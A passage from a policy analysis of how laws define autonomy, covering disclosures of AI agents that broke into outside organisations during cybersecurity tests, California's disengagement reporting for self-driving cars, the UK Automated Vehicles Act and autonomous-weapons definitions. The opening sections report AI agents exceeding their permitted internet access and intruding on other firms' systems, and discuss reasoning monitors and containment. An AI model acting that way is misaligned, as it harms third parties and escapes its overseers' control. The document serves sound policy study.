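If duties begin at release, a company has a reason to keep its strongest models internal for longer and use them for more of its own work. If they begin at pre-training, it has a reason to cut tests off from the internet entirely. That would make tests safer but less realistic, and models already recognise many tests as artificial. Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how to weigh realism against the danger of giving a model internet access before release.

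The effect on record-keeping may matter more. As under the US state laws, a company that does not have to look for incidents is legally safer if it keeps fewer records. The intrusions might never have been discovered if Anthropic had not looked for them. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

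Records only help if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand their significance. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was already monitoring much of its training and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. A duty to report near misses might have forced somebody to collect the May and June events in one place.

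The companies varied widely in how quickly they disclosed. OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so six days after identifying its three incidents. Google's breaches took place in May but became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse. Google did inform the three companies that were breached. The date it learned of the breaches is not public, so the delay after discovery may have been shorter than four months.

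The reported proceedings concern OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that disclosed first. Companies could conclude that volunteering information invites an investigation, particularly since the AI Office responded to the pair's voluntary documents by demanding more. The Commission could counter this by treating a late or missing report more severely than a promptly reported incident. Its attention to the RubyGems case is a step in that direction. Bot Mutiny notes that the scientific panel has already raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

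### The reasons developers gave for changing

All three companies changed their testing. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside vendors. Google adjusted its procedures with its testing partner.

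Neither company gives the AI Act as a reason for these changes, though they came within weeks of the start of the Commission's powers. OpenAI attributes its measures to the incident and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, and Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies had an interest in appearing to act on their own initiative, but the order of events supports their explanations. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and ten days before the powers took effect.

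So far, the law has most clearly affected what companies tell the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions that they could previously have declined. To say whether its models can break out of the environments they run in, a developer needs evidence of whether its barriers hold against its own best agents. If the Commission keeps asking, developers could start measuring containment routinely, whether or not they ever sell the model being tested.

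## Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as older definitions of autonomy

The AI laws covered so far refer to autonomy in general, without naming a specific task that the system does by itself. Older rules on cars and weapons do name a task. A car is autonomous if it does the driving, and a weapon is autonomous if it picks its own targets. The US military adopted its definition in 2012, and California began collecting data from self-driving tests in 2014, so any effects have had more than ten years to appear.

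### How SAE J3016 divides the driving task

Most regulators describe driving automation with J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Cihon and colleagues summarise its levels as depending on how restricted the driving environment is, who performs the driving task, and who steps in when the system cannot continue (the "fallback"). The environment in which a feature can operate, such as motorways in dry weather, is its "operational design domain". The "dynamic driving task" covers steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing a destination.

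| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
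| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

A driving feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it drives. A feature that takes a car across a city without a mistake is still Level 2 if the manufacturer expects the person at the wheel to watch the road.

Car manufacturers had some control over which rules applied to them. Section 227.02 of the California Code of Regulations, as it stood in 2024, defined "autonomous mode" as technology performing the dynamic driving task, whether or not a person was supervising. But driver-assistance features fell outside the testing rules. In late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its city-driving feature was only Level 2, and so did not report on it, although customers were using it on public roads.

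The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed a definition that also covers vehicles "capable" of driving without a person monitoring them. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the final rules let the department consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage when it classifies a vehicle, so the manufacturer's own label no longer determines the classification.

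### How disengagements became a ranking

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes these as occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for the car to operate safely. Each report gave the date, location and cause of every disengagement and the monthly mileage of every car.

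Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements every year because no other public data covered so many competitors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best company's rate as 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 and 76 in 2019, an improvement from about 5,100 to 13,200 miles per disengagement.

Both figures are Waymo's. Baidu reported a better rate for 2019, with 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050. With so few events, Baidu's true rate could plausibly have been between one per 8,300 miles and one per 49,000, so we can't tell from the data which company did better. The year before, Baidu had reported about one disengagement every 206 miles. Outsiders could not tell how much of this nearly ninetyfold improvement came from better software.

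### Why the ranking was a poor measure of safety

Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles on city streets and once every 20,000 on motorways. The table shows what its developer might report after 100,000 miles, with the same software in every row.

| Testing and reporting | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% city streets | 81 | 1,235 |
| 80% motorways | 24 | 4,167 |
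| 80% city streets, with cautious drivers who take over twice as often | 162 | 617 |
| 80% city streets, reporting only the one takeover in nine that the company thinks safety required | 9 | 11,111 |

The company with the most careful drivers gets the worst score. A developer that wanted to improve its ranking could tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

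Researchers could not correct for the choice of route. The reports gave the location of each disengagement, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that they did not record the types of road the cars drove on. Without the number of miles driven on each type, nobody can calculate a separate disengagement rate for city streets. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) concludes that the lack of information on place and time often made it impossible to compare a system's safety with that of other systems or human drivers.

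The definition was also open to interpretation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes California's rule as covering only "certain safety-relevant disengagements". The DMV now says the same rule required companies to report any deactivation, including "precautionary or routine interventions". Waymo's reading fits the old wording better, which referred to takeovers needed for safe operation. But if the regulator and a leading company understood the rule differently, other companies probably interpreted it in different ways too.

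Manual takeover rates ranged from 0.0002 to 3 per mile across manufacturers, according to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023). Differences in software are unlikely to explain a 15,000-fold range. Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the counting method mattered. Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile over the whole period, but about one every 2,000 miles after it began counting only "important" disengagements partway through.

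The link between disengagements and crashes is weak. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of earlier studies of the data, cites one analysis that found an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements. That could mean most takeovers were unnecessary, or that the drivers prevented most of the accidents. The reports do not show what the car would have done by itself, so they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

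*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* also found that reportable crashes rose from about 1.7 per 100,000 miles before 2017 to 4.9 in 2017 and 2018, while the best disengagement rate was improving. This does not prove that the cars became more dangerous, because Cruise, which tested mainly on crowded San Francisco streets, accounted for 46% of the collision reports. But anyone who judged safety by the best disengagement rate would have missed the rise in crashes.

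### What the reporting rule changed

Apple's new counting method is the clearest documented change in reporting, but it does not show that Apple wanted a better rank. The company may have adopted the narrower reading that others already used.

There is no comparable evidence that companies chose easier roads, and the reports could not have shown it if they had. Cruise chose harder ones, keeping most of its testing in San Francisco even though this hurt its score. It argued publicly that its cars learned more on difficult streets. By early 2020 both Cruise and Waymo were telling the public to disregard the metric.

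Engineering priorities are harder to judge. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a finding that car-initiated disengagements had become less common while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. The review takes this as a sign that drivers still did not trust the technology. It could also mean that the cars had become worse at detecting their own errors, or that developers had concentrated on the failures the software detected.

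The rule did prompt research. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* attributes the number of studies on disengagements and accidents partly to the data California required companies to provide. Most of these studies analyse the reports statistically, but some look for better measures. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* proposes mapping where drivers intervene and tests the idea on four months of data from the University of California San Diego's vehicles.

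In its paper, Waymo went further and simulated what would have happened without each takeover. Over more than 6.1 million miles of driving, it reported 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 that occurred only in simulation. This comes much closer to measuring safety than counting takeovers does, but the results depend on Waymo's own simulator, including its assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

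### What California requires instead

California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 because, in the DMV's words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the DMV explains as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Companies had asked for the change, arguing that the old rule made them report routine events.

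The new definition should remove much of the noise, but it may remove some useful information too. Suppose a car with working sensors and software mistakes a pedestrian in dark clothing for a shadow, and the test driver brakes. The old rule clearly counted this as a disengagement, but under the new one the developer can argue that nothing malfunctioned and the car merely reached the limits of its design. Safety researchers would learn more from this case than from a broken sensor, so the reports' usefulness to them depends heavily on how the DMV interprets "malfunction".

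Other measures may catch some of what this one misses. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking, driverless cars that become immobilised, collisions and miles travelled. According to Inside Global Tech, the exact duties depend on the permit type and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Hard braking could itself be subject to Goodhart's law, because a developer can reduce it without improving safety by making the car slower to brake, rather than by keeping a longer, safer distance from other cars.

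A developer must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before starting driverless testing, and another 50,000 driverless miles before starting commercial service. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each phase. Even 500,000 miles is too few to show much about rare crashes, so the DMV also requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with a description of the supporting evidence. The safety case must address "AI safety", which the DMV describes as risks unique to machine learning. The DMV acknowledges that no single standard covers automated driving, and it lets each company explain which methods it used.

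### The British comparison with a careful driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car does not qualify, however well it drives, because its driver must monitor it. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature designed for autonomous travel and be able to travel that way safely and legally.

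The government must set out what "safely" means in a statement of principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard names the property the public cares about rather than a proxy for it, but that property is very hard to measure directly. Britain has roughly 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is safer than this average, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so showing that the fleet is as safe as careful drivers would take even more miles.

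British officials will therefore need indirect evidence too, such as near misses, traffic offences and simulations. Unlike California's disengagement rule, the Act at least makes clear what this evidence is supposed to show. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so its effect on developers is still unknown.

### Selecting and engaging targets

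The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems"* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" after someone has activated it, with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 version referred to a "human operator". Removing "human" changed little, since the directive still defines an operator as a person.

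If an operator points out one tank to a drone and the drone follows and destroys it, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten square kilometres, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, because a tank model is a class and not a specific group. Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon interprets "specific target groups" when a computer vision system identifies the targets. The Pentagon's definition is still much more precise than "varying levels of autonomy", because an investigator can ask who chose the target.

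The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases. Systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials often claim it does.

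The directive's testing rules are more detailed than its rule on judgment. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further input. After a software change, testers must check that no safety feature has become weaker. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target, so developers cannot meet the requirement with a weapon that never fires. But it sets no failure rate and requires only "sufficient confidence".

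It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include new testing methods and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This is direct evidence that the policy called for safety research, but not of which methods resulted.

### The definition from Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of government experts, described these weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. "Identify" was removed in an earlier draft and later restored, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The word could matter because, read literally, the definition excludes a weapon that selects and engages a target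 after a person has identified it.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by describing its product differently, as it sometimes can under J3016 or the EU's high-risk rules. Like the Pentagon, the chair also distinguishes a formation that personnel have selected from a class of targets within which the machine chooses.

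Agreement on the definition did not settle what should follow from it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" possible rules by 2028 but did not commit to making them binding. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether the September report was "Consensus Without Agreement".

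### Why human control is hard to test

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which became the usual term for what many states want to preserve. The December 2025 draft from Geneva called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. States disagree on what this requires. Turkey said in September that it does not mean constant direct control, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

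Evaluators could test control by hiding 10 false targets among 200 and counting how many false targets the operator rejects and how many genuine ones the operator approves. They would need both counts because an operator who rejected half of all targets at random would still catch about 5 of the false ones. The result would depend on fatigue, time pressure and display quality, all of which are worse in combat than in a test.

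The operator test also counts only control exercised at the moment of firing, so it would miss the case of an officer who exercises some control in advance by limiting a weapon to one valley for two hours. The December draft included limits of this kind on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. Engineers can check whether a weapon obeys each limit, but not whether the limits are "context-appropriate", because that is a judgment about a particular battle.

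The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, but it has also shaped research on self-driving cars. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person who understands the system must be answerable for what it does. Researchers in the Netherlands then applied these conditions to automated driving. This work produced a theory of control more than a way to measure it.

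According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Anthropic's terms bar the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight, and the Pentagon pressed the company to change those terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The ban, as WILPF describes it, may cover fewer weapons than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop.

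### Writing a task-based definition for AI agents

When a definition names a task, evaluators can count specific events. For a car, they can record who was driving, on what kind of road, and who took over. For a weapon, they can record who selected the target and whether the weapon stayed inside its area. The disengagement reports show that such counts can still mislead, but researchers could identify what was wrong with them because the car's task was clear.

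An AI agent's task is whatever its user asks for. A coding agent might repair a test and then move a customer database, so a law cannot list the parts of its job the way J3016 lists steering and braking. The agent also has no obvious equivalent of a fallback. A car in trouble can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete. Cihon and colleagues' autonomy scale for such agents does not include fallbacks.

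Legislators could instead copy the weapons rules and name the actions that matter most, such as spending money, deleting data or entering another organisation's computers without approval. Such a rule would clearly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It would be harder to apply to an agent that can write and run its own code, because the agent can reach the same result through steps that nobody thought to list. Directive 3000.09 avoids this difficulty by excluding "cyberspace capabilities".

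Regulators would also need a unit to replace the mile. One action by an agent can be a keystroke or a bank transfer, so a developer could halve the agent's rate of unapproved actions by having it work in smaller steps.
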